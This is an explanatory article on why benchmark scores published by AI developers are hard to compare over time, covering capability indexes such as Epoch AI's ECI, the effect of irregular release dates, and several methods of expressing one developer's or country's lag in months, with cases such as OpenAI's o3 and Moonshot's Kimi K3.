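# Timing and comparability of benchmark results reported by different AI developers

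## What is a benchmark score, and which date belongs to it?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish test results when they announce or release a new model. Customers, investors and governments compare these results to judge who leads and by how much. But each developer chooses when to publish, so one developer's best public model may be a week old while a rival's is five months old, with a successor almost ready. Two developers that build equally good models can therefore look months apart, and the one that seems behind may have the better unreleased model.

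Anyone who wants to correct for this has to know what exactly somebody measured, and on what day the result should count.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and releases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. FrontierMath, a typical benchmark, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models and keeps a public database of results, developed it with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the version in use from 2025 until June 2026, which had 290 problems in its main private set. A correct answer earned one point and anything else earned zero, so a model that solved 29 of the 290 scored 10%.

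A model needs a harness to take a test. The harness consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the software that passes it the problems, the tools it can use and the limits that determine when it must stop. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, people also call the harness a scaffold. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath lets the model write Python code and run it for up to 30 seconds at a time. The model has a limit of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 of them.

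The same model can get different scores with different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, got 63% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

A model's release date is the first day that people outside the developer can use it. A limited release is open only to testers or customers the developer chooses, while a general release is open to anyone who signs up. The public frontier is the highest score that any released model has reached by a given date. Suppose the best released model in March scores 40% on some benchmark, and in June a rival releases one that scores 55%. The public frontier stays at 40% throughout April and May, even if either company already has a higher-scoring model that it hasn't released.

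### One scale for models that took different tests

Developers don't all report the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops distinguishing good models once they all score close to 100%. To compare models across companies and years, researchers use item response theory, a method from school examinations. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers, even when students took different exams.

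CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model with capability 2 has a σ(1), or 73%, chance of solving a task of difficulty 1. Its chance is 50% on a task of difficulty 2 and 27% on a task of difficulty 3.

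Now take two models that have no test in common. Model A took test X and scored 73%. Model B took test Y and scored 50%. On raw scores A looks much better. But a third model, C, took both tests and scored 50% on X and 27% on Y. Assume for simplicity that all the tasks within a test are equally hard, and call C's capability 0. Since C solved half of X, the difficulty of X is also 0. Since C solved 27% of Y, the difficulty of Y is 1. A's 73% on X then puts A at 1, and B's 50% on Y puts B at 1 as well. They are equally capable, and B simply took the harder test. (Everything here hangs on C. If C's scores are off, so is the comparison.)

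I set C at 0 only for convenience, and any other starting number would have done, because the formula uses differences alone.

Every index therefore needs a convention for its units. CAISI chose units in which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points higher should solve it 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1).

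The index that comes up most often in comparisons between developers is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that merges many benchmarks into one capability number per model. It applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that places models and benchmarks on a single scale. ECI works with whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a third quantity to the formula:

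expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 20 percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

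Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). A model gets a value only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new data can change earlier ones. Such a re-estimate is called a refit. Claude Fable 5 was at 161.0 in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table and at 162.5 in a later one.

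In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, GPT-5 had the highest public ECI score, 150, from 7 August 2025 until 7 October, when GPT-5 Pro took the lead with 150.3. The 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so this change at the top may be noise.

Epoch AI estimates a model's capability from benchmark scores alone and adds the release date afterwards, so an accurate estimate can still be plotted at the wrong date.

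### The dates a model can carry

A model can have up to seven dated events, usually in about this order. The last column shows which of them Epoch AI's model table includes.

| Event | What happens | Column in Epoch AI's table |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer stops changing the model | None |
| Internal availability | The developer's own staff can first use it | None |
| Developer's test | The developer runs the benchmarks it will publish | None |
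| Announcement | The developer presents the model and its scores | "Publication date", in some cases |
| Limited release | Chosen outsiders get access | None of its own |
| General release | Anyone who signs up gets access | "Version release date" |
| Independent test | An outside organisation runs its own benchmarks | None |

The events in the top three rows happen inside the company, and outsiders usually don't learn when. Independent testers often date their own reports, so readers can look up that date.

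The table's "Publication date" column seems to follow the model's name more than the particular version. For example, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a release date of 20 November 2024 but a publication date of 13 May 2024, when the original GPT-4o came out. Some rows have no dates, including one for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The developer's test may not have a single date. OpenAI published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and then changed them. Forlini found that the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% by the following evening. OpenAI explained that results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model, so some of the variation can come from testing different versions of Astra.

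Most comparisons use the release date. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a database that links every evaluation to the model's release date, so a score that Epoch AI measures months later can appear on a chart at the release date. This makes sense for customers, since the model was on sale from that day. The date the model became available internally would be much better for determining which company first learned to build such a model, but it isn't public.

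### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is an older but unusually well-documented case. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024. Simon Willison, who live-blogged the announcement, noted that OpenAI was opening the model that day to researchers who wanted to help with safety testing. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the announcement (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI's table lists both dates, but its public page, *o3*, lists only the April one.

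The December scores and the April scores were far apart:

| Benchmark | Preview version, December 2024 | Released version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the easier of the two rows to interpret, because the same organisation ran both tests on a semi-private set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% for the preview with 6 samples per puzzle. The preview reached 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computing power, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the April figures for the released model, 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

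At the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. The 53% is therefore the best score that ARC Prize considered reliable, and o3 may have been capable of a higher one.

The released o3 differed from the preview in several ways that may explain its lower score. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models. The released model also had less computing power available for each answer. The preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The released version could read images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. ARC Prize did not test these differences separately, so it is unknown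 how much each contributed to the drop.

Nearly everything changed between the two FrontierMath results for o3. OpenAI ran the December test itself and got 25.2%, which The Decoder reported when earlier models had not passed 2%. Epoch AI published its result for the released model on 18 April 2025, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, put it at about 10%. Epoch AI has offered three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, it may have let the model compute for longer, or the gap may come from the problems, since OpenAI's run used 180 and Epoch AI's used 290. The model itself had also changed between the two tests.

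Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and could see the solutions to most of them. That access is a good reason to want an outside test, but it doesn't make the December figure false. Neither does the 10%, which comes from a different version tested under different conditions.

The two figures also can't be compared with current FrontierMath scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

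Whether Google led in the spring of 2025 depends on the date assigned to o3's score. Epoch AI's frontier list has o3 at 147.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed with a release date of 31 March 2025, at 144.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for a little over two weeks if o3's score counts from its April release, but never led if the score counts from the December announcement. April is the right date because the score describes the version that OpenAI released then. The list has no separate entry for the December preview.

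## How do irregular release dates distort comparisons?

A comparison between developers can mislead even when every score has the correct date, because developers work on their models all year but the public sees the results on only a few days.

### A slope inside, a staircase outside

Inside a company, capability grows more or less steadily as researchers improve the data, training methods and software. The company's public score jumps on the day of a release and stays flat until the next one. On a chart, the public score is a staircase below the slope of internal capability. If the company releases each model as soon as it is ready, the two meet only on release days.

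How far a developer's best public score falls below its underlying progress depends on the release age, which is the time since the developer last released a model that raised that score. The gap is zero on release day, one month of progress after a month, and five months of progress after five months. If the industry trend keeps rising, the developer's lag behind it also grows by one month per month until the next release, which removes all of that added lag at once.

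Suppose two developers, A and B, are always equally capable. Both improve by 1.25 ECI points a month and release every six months, but B releases three months after A.

| Month | Event | Real capability of both | A's public score | B's public score | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A releases | 150 | 150 | 146.25 | A, by 3.75 |
| 3 | B releases | 153.75 | 150 | 153.75 | B, by 3.75 |
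| 6 | A releases | 157.5 | 157.5 | 153.75 | A, by 3.75 |
| 9 | B releases | 161.25 | 157.5 | 161.25 | B, by 3.75 |

The simplest way to convert a score gap into months is to divide it by the monthly rate of improvement, so a gap of 3.75 points at 1.25 points a month is three months. Although the two developers are always equal, one appears three months ahead of the other on any day of the year, and the lead changes hands four times a year.

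In practice, the lead changes faster than that. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2026 seem to show steady progress reaching the public as a single jump. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI reached 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Anthropic passed it on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. OpenAI's best public score didn't change until GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored only 161.1. A September entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's newest model. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 5 points in 19 weeks, so OpenAI's gain of a little over 4 points is roughly what steady work since April would have produced.

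### The average effect

In the illustration, the errors cancel over a year because A and B release equally often, but they don't cancel when one developer releases more often than the other.

When a developer releases a model every six months, the age of its latest release climbs from zero to six months between releases. The average is three months, compared with one month for a developer that releases every two months. If the two developers are equally good, the one that releases less often will therefore look two months behind on average, or 2.5 ECI points at the growth rate used above.

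Uneven intervals raise the average age of a developer's latest release, even when the number of releases stays the same. If a developer releases twice a year at even six-month intervals, its latest release is 3 months old on average. If the intervals alternate between 1 month and 11 months, the average rises to 5.1 months. This is because eleven-twelfths of the year falls inside the long interval, where the average age is 5.5 months, and only one-twelfth falls inside the short one, where it is half a month.

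The general formula is

mean release age = E(P²) / (2E(P))

where P is the interval between releases and E means the average over all intervals. It follows from some simple bookkeeping. An interval of P months takes up P months of the calendar, at an average age of P/2, so it contributes P²/2 to the total. Dividing the sum of those contributions by the total time gives the formula. For intervals of 1 and 11 months, E(P²) is 61 and E(P) is 6, which gives 61/12, or 5.1. People who wait for buses run into the same arithmetic: most passengers turn up during the long gaps, because the long gaps take up most of the day.

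A public score is out of date for a second reason if the developer held the finished model back before releasing it. Call that time the release delay. Then, for a follower and a leader,

average apparent lag = true lag + difference in mean release age + difference in release delay

where each difference is the follower's figure minus the leader's. The formula also works for a single day, with the actual release ages on that day in place of the means.

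Differences in how often developers release models and how long they hold them back can reverse the developers' apparent order. Suppose one developer is a month ahead, but releases every six months and holds each model back for two. Its rival releases every two months and holds each model back for one. On average, a developer's latest model has been out for half its release interval, which is three months for the first developer and one for its rival. The first developer therefore appears −1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 2 months behind.

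All this assumes that both developers improve at the same steady rate and that every release counted in P raises the developer's own best score. Either assumption can be wrong. A new training method can bring a sudden real gain, and a failed training run can leave a developer with nothing better to release, in which case its flat public score is accurate. Many releases are also smaller, cheaper models that could not have beaten the developer's best score. For example, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google kept releasing models from its fast, low-cost line while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not been released in September, although its chief executive had promised it for June.

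### How often developers release

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) collected the dates of 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Google's interval got longer in 2026, but that didn't last. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

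SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor versions, so its release counts are lower. For the four quarters up to June 2026, it counts six major releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and none from Meta.

The release-age formula, though, depends only on releases that raised a developer's own best score. Based on the scores in Epoch AI's table, Google had two such releases in SwiftAlerts' four quarters and Meta had one. Meta's was Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, which scored about 20 points above its previous best. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both omit Muse Spark and say Meta has released no frontier model since April 2025.

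The dates and scores in Epoch AI's table are enough to calculate the release ages directly. The figures below cover the 434 days from 5 June 2025 to 13 August 2026. Any wait that began earlier counts in full.

| Developer or group | New own bests | Longest wait for one | Mean release age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 75 days | 32 days |
| OpenAI | 7 | 112 days (not yet over) | 35 days |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 144 days | 57 days |
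| Google | 3 | 175 days | 77 days |
| xAI | 5 | 223 days | 85 days |
| Meta | 3 | 367 days | 162 days |
| All US developers together | 9 | 65 days (not yet over) | 26 days |
| All Chinese developers together | 10 | 66 days | 26 days |

xAI, the developer of Grok, shows how much uneven intervals cost. It set more new bests than Google and still had a higher mean release age, because two of its five came 15 days apart and then nothing better followed for 223 days.

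Google's mean release age was 45 days higher than Anthropic's, so Google would have looked about a month and a half behind on average even if the two companies had been equally good throughout. A small change in one score would have reduced this gap considerably. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, missed Google's previous best by 0.2 points, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score. If it had scored just above that best, the 175-day wait would have split into two of about 88 days, and Google's mean release age would have been 59 days instead of 77.

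Timing also can't explain all of Google's lag that summer. When Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, its release age was zero, yet the model scored 5.4 points below Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 4.6 months. Claude Fable 5 was already 65 days old, so if Anthropic had kept improving at the usual rate, the single-day version of the formula gives a lag of nearly seven months. Google's released models were behind, but these scores don't show how good its unreleased flagship was.

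### Distance from the trend

The staircase also appears when you measure each developer against a trend line instead of a rival. A calculation from early 2026 used a line rising 15 ECI points a year and converted each developer's distance from it into months. The table shows each developer's smallest and largest distances and the month each occurred.

| Developer | Closest to the trend | Furthest behind it |
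|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 month behind (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months behind (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
| Alibaba (China) | 3.3 months behind (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
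| Mistral (France) | 4.6 months behind (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 months behind (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

For each of the first six developers, the best and worst moments were no more than about three months apart. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had both in the same month. A report written in February 2025 could have put Anthropic seven months behind or one month behind, depending on whether the writer finished before or after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 24th.

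The day before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, Anthropic's previous best model was 124 days (4.1 months) old. The release reduced Anthropic's distance from the trend by 5.9 months. About 70% of that improvement was therefore progress expected from steady growth since October. The rest came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet being better than expected from the trend.

Timing explains little of OpenAI's even more dramatic swing in late 2024, when it went from 5.7 months behind in September to 1.6 months ahead in December. Its previous best model, a version of GPT-4o, was only 37 days old when o1-mini came out on 12 September and beat it by 7.6 points. Steady growth would have added about 1.5 points in that time. OpenAI's o1 models were the first to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that such models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed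 by progress two to three times as fast as before. Correcting OpenAI's September score for release age alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement that followed.

Mistral's and Meta's lags were each at their largest in the last month of the calculation, so they may have still been growing when it ended, and Meta's certainly was. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was about six months behind the trend by Epoch AI's current line. Meta had released its previous best model a year earlier, so about 12 months of its apparent lag just before Muse Spark came from the time since that release.

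xAI's figure contains a quirk of dating as well. Epoch AI lists 17 February 2025 as the publication date of Grok 3 but 9 April as the release date of the version it tested. An analyst who went by the earlier date would have ended xAI's long wait seven weeks sooner and found a smaller maximum.

### Why groups look fresher than single developers

Comparisons often set one developer against "the frontier", or one country against another. A group's best score goes up whenever any member releases a better model, so it rarely stays the same for long.

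Suppose three equally capable developers each release every six months. If their releases are evenly spaced, the group has a new best every two months, and its latest release is one month old on average. If their schedules are independent, the average age is a month and a half. A fourth developer, equally capable and also releasing every six months, has a latest release that is three months old on average. It will look one and a half to two months behind the group, and any of the three would look equally far behind if it swapped places with the fourth. Measurement error also favors the group, since its best score is the highest of several noisy ones.

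Segreto found this effect in the release counts. The seven developers together released a flagship model every 8 days in the first half of 2026, far more often than any of them did alone. In the table of release ages above, the best US model at any given time was 26 days old on average, younger than the average for any single developer. DeepSeek's average was 57 days, so a comparison with the US frontier should make DeepSeek look about a month further behind than it is.

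The same correction barely changes the comparison between the United States and China. China also has many developers, and its best model was also 26 days old on average, so the two release ages cancel out. The average gap between the countries may have other faults, but over those 14 months one side releasing more often didn't cause it.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese model at the time and found the last date when the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date, so it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears.

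Irregular release dates explain much of the maximum lag of 14 months, which runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Judging by Epoch AI's later table, China's best score had not changed for 187 days before that, and this pause makes up about six of the 14 months. The seven-month average is much better evidence of the lag than either end of the range.

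### Removing the steps afterwards

A fairly good remedy for past dates is to draw a straight line from each release to the next, instead of carrying the old score forward until the next release. In the illustration, A scores 150 in month 0 and 157.5 in month 6, so the line puts it at 153.75 in month 3, the same as B's score on that day. The two developers come out equal on every date between their releases.

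Epoch AI used this method as a check when it studied whether progress had sped up, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. A developer that switches from releasing every six months to every two cuts the mean age of its latest release from three months to one. If its scores improve by 1.25 points a month, the switch gives its average public score a one-time boost of 2.5 points, even though its researchers are working no faster. Epoch AI's main conclusions held whether it carried scores forward or drew lines between them.

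Because the lines run from one release date to another, any delay in a release shifts them. Each line also needs a later release as its endpoint, so the method cannot cover the period since a developer's latest release. It can compare developers over earlier periods, but a comparison of where they stand today has to wait for their next releases.

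## How is a lead between developers expressed in months?

Dividing a score gap by the monthly rate of improvement is only one way to convert it to months, and other methods can give very different results. In July 2026, one analyst published figures ranging from 1.2 to 11 months for how far Chinese developers were behind American ones. The lowest and highest figures came from different indexes and methods, and the highest was a forecast.

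### Points, months and direction

The score gap is the difference in score between two developers' best models on one date. The lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching it, and people measure it in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

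Suppose the leader is at 160 points and the follower is at 154, so the score gap is 6. The leader has been gaining a point a month, which means it passed 154 six months ago. The backward-looking lag is therefore six months. If the follower gains 2 points a month from now on, it will reach 160 in three months. If it gains only half a point a month, it will need a year. For steady progress:

backward-looking lag = score gap / leader's past rate of improvement

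forward-looking lag = score gap / follower's future rate of improvement

Because these rates change, a lag can shrink while the score gap stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. A follower that always stays 7 points behind is 14 months behind at the slower pace and 6 months behind at the faster one. The lag is shorter because the leader reached the follower's current score more recently, even though the follower hasn't caught up.

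### Why the forward-looking lag has to wait

Anyone can look up when the leader was at the follower's present level, because the leader's past scores are on record, but measuring how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level requires scores that don't exist yet.

Much of the work on lags compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the closed frontier on its release in January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. This is a backward-looking lag, measured from DeepSeek-R1's release. Someone looking forward in September could have asked how long open-weight models would take to catch up with the closed frontier of that month,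 and the answer would also have been 130 days, but nobody knew that yet.

Grouping past lags by the date they began can also make recent lags look too short, because the longer ones have not ended yet. Suppose followers need either three or nine months to match a new level, equally often, so the average lag is six months. By December, followers have matched every level the leader reached in January, and the average for those levels is six months. For the levels the leader reached in August, only the three-month lags are complete, so the average is three. The lag seems to have halved, even though followers still take just as long to catch up. Grouping lags by the date they ended avoids this error.

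Even a backward-looking lag needs a date attached, because it keeps growing between the follower's releases. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached its score at the start of September. Raschka had it at 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures compare the same two models, so the increase from about two months to three doesn't show that Moonshot was falling back. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, was 177 days behind on 3 December, but it had been out for only two days, so almost all of that lag existed when it was released.

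### The bracket between two models

A follower's score rarely equals one of the leader's scores exactly, so the bracket uses the two nearest models on the leader's frontier, one scoring just below the follower and one just above. The leader presumably passed the follower's level between those two releases, so the lag is at most the time since the older release and at least the time since the newer one.

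Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an example from the Cyber ECI, a version of the index for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a score of 160. That score fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so they put GLM-5.3 about six to seven months behind.

This method is the easiest to check because it needs only a few scores and release dates, and it assumes nothing about how scores improve over time. But the width of the bracket can mislead, because it depends only on the time between the leader's releases. If two of the leader's models came out in the same week, the bracket is a few days wide, even when the scores are too noisy to show whether the follower belongs between them.

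Many published lags are just the lower end of a bracket. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the formula

gap = D − T

where D is the follower's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out 3.4 months behind by this rule in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached its level in March. Raschka uses the same rule. It is simple and consistent, but unless the two scores are equal, it starts the clock at a model that was already better than the follower. The result therefore leans towards short lags.

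The formula also leaves out everything the leader has done since T. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5, released a week or so earlier, scored 60. As yaroslavvb points out, the 3.4 months measure the gap at GLM-5.2's level, not its distance from the best closed model. If Claude Fable 5 had scored 80, the lag would still have been 3.4 months. This is a good reason to report the score gap next to the lag.

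### The distance between trend lines

Another way is to fit a smooth line through each side's best scores over time and measure the horizontal distance between the two lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It also depends less on who released a model most recently.

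The result depends on the type of line fitted. The Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, so scaling01 fits an S-shaped curve to it and a straight line to the ECI, which has no maximum. A smooth line also hides sudden changes. OpenAI's jump with its first reasoning models in late 2024 would have looked like an outlier at the time, but it turned out to be the start of a faster trend. scaling01 accepts that the method could therefore be unfair to a new model.

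If the two lines have different slopes, the distance between them also depends on where one measures it. In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, published a fit to data from METR. METR, a research nonprofit, scores a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

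Those doubling times mean that the lag falls by 1.6 months with every doubling of task length. If it is 4.4 months for ten-hour tasks, then on the same two lines it was 6 months for five-hour tasks and will be 2.8 months for twenty-hour tasks. The single figure of 4.4 months is right for only one point on the lines. (Continuing them far enough would make open models overtake closed ones, which is a much riskier use of the same fit.)

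### First crossings of fixed thresholds

A study from May 2026 measured the lead of closed models over open-weight models without using an index. It used 17 benchmarks, 8 with private questions and 9 with public ones, and set a threshold at every 5% on most of them. For each threshold, the lead is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. This gave about 110 data points.

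One study found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability. It may still be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score, according to the study.

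An advantage of this method is that refitting an index cannot change its results, but it measures something different from the bracket. Suppose closed models first reached 20% on a benchmark in January, 30% in April and 40% in July. In September, an open-weight model jumps from 15% to 40%. It crosses all three thresholds at once, with lags of eight, five and two months, for an average of five. By the "first date at least as high" rule, the same model is only two months behind. For this reason, one of the study's data points gives Kimi K2.5 a gap of about ten months, although the authors agree that the model itself was less far behind.

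Many thresholds are still open, meaning that a closed model has crossed them and no open-weight model has. The study leaves these out and dates every completed gap by the open-weight model's release. This is the right way to prevent the false narrowing in the January and August example. But if developers of open-weight models released nothing for a year, the study would gain no new data points and its latest average would stay the same, while the actual lag grew by 12 months.

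Chance favors whichever side has more models tested. Suppose each of four closed models is slightly too weak to score 50% reliably, but has a one-in-four chance of passing that mark by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, compared with 25% for a single open-weight model of the same ability. The measured lag will therefore tend to start too early and end too late, making it look longer than it is. The authors acknowledge this bias and note that most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, but they don't correct for it.

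Few benchmarks test every important release, so the first model recorded as crossing a threshold may not be the first that could have. The authors dropped the data point for a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the gap by much. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions. The authors overruled some of them, in every case to put a data point back in, and published the reasoning. The procedure is sensible, but another team could have kept different data points and arrived at a different lag.

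### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

In its May 2026 study of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI averaged the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May, much as it had done for China and the United States. It counted each lag from the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than the best open-weight model, whereas the earlier comparison had treated scores within one point as equal.

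Epoch AI tests whether an older leader is "not significantly better" than an open-weight model by using many bootstrap samples, which are artificial data sets made by drawing at random from the real one. For each sample, it draws benchmark scores from its full collection, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all, and re-estimates every model's ECI. It then compares the two models within each sample. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

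By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher point estimate, the lag was six months. The average score gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length when the index was launched. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

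Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how the rule can shorten a lag by months. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples, and also GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the count would start in early February, just before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and the lag would be 3.7 months.

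I would put more weight on the six-month figure than on the headline four. The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. An equally cautious rule in the other direction would require the follower to win in 95% of the samples, and the lag would then be six months or more. Four months is therefore near the low end of what the data allow.

The rule can also make a model with few test results look less far behind than an equally good model with more. The score of the model with fewer results is very uncertain, so that model wins in 5% of the samples more easily.

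Dividing the 8-point gap by a rate of 14 points a year gives another answer for the same period, nearly seven months. Part of the difference from six months comes from the staircase, since the strict rule, like the formula D − T, counts time only from when the leader releases a better model.

The day-by-day method is good at describing the situation of someone who can use only open-weight models, because its average includes the time they spend waiting between releases. A lag measured only on release days leaves that time out.

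An earlier study by Epoch AI, from October 2025, found an average lag of 3.5 months, which it reported as "around 3 months". The later figure of four months does not establish that open-weight models fell further behind between the two studies, because the studies used different methods and four months is within the earlier estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The earlier study averaged the horizontal distance between the two frontiers over score levels, while the later one averaged over days.

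Epoch AI thinks its May estimate may understate the lag, in part because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The threshold study found the same pattern in that month. Together, the two studies suggest that a four-month lag is too short for private tests, but they can't be used to correct it precisely because one averages over days and the other over thresholds.

### Kimi K3

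Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its scores started an argument about whether China had caught up with the United States. scaling01 applied several of these methods to K3.

| Question | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago did US developers release the models just above and just below Kimi K3? | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| How far apart are the US and Chinese trend lines? | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
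| How long after Claude Mythos Preview will a Chinese model match it? | No estimate | 8.6–11 months |

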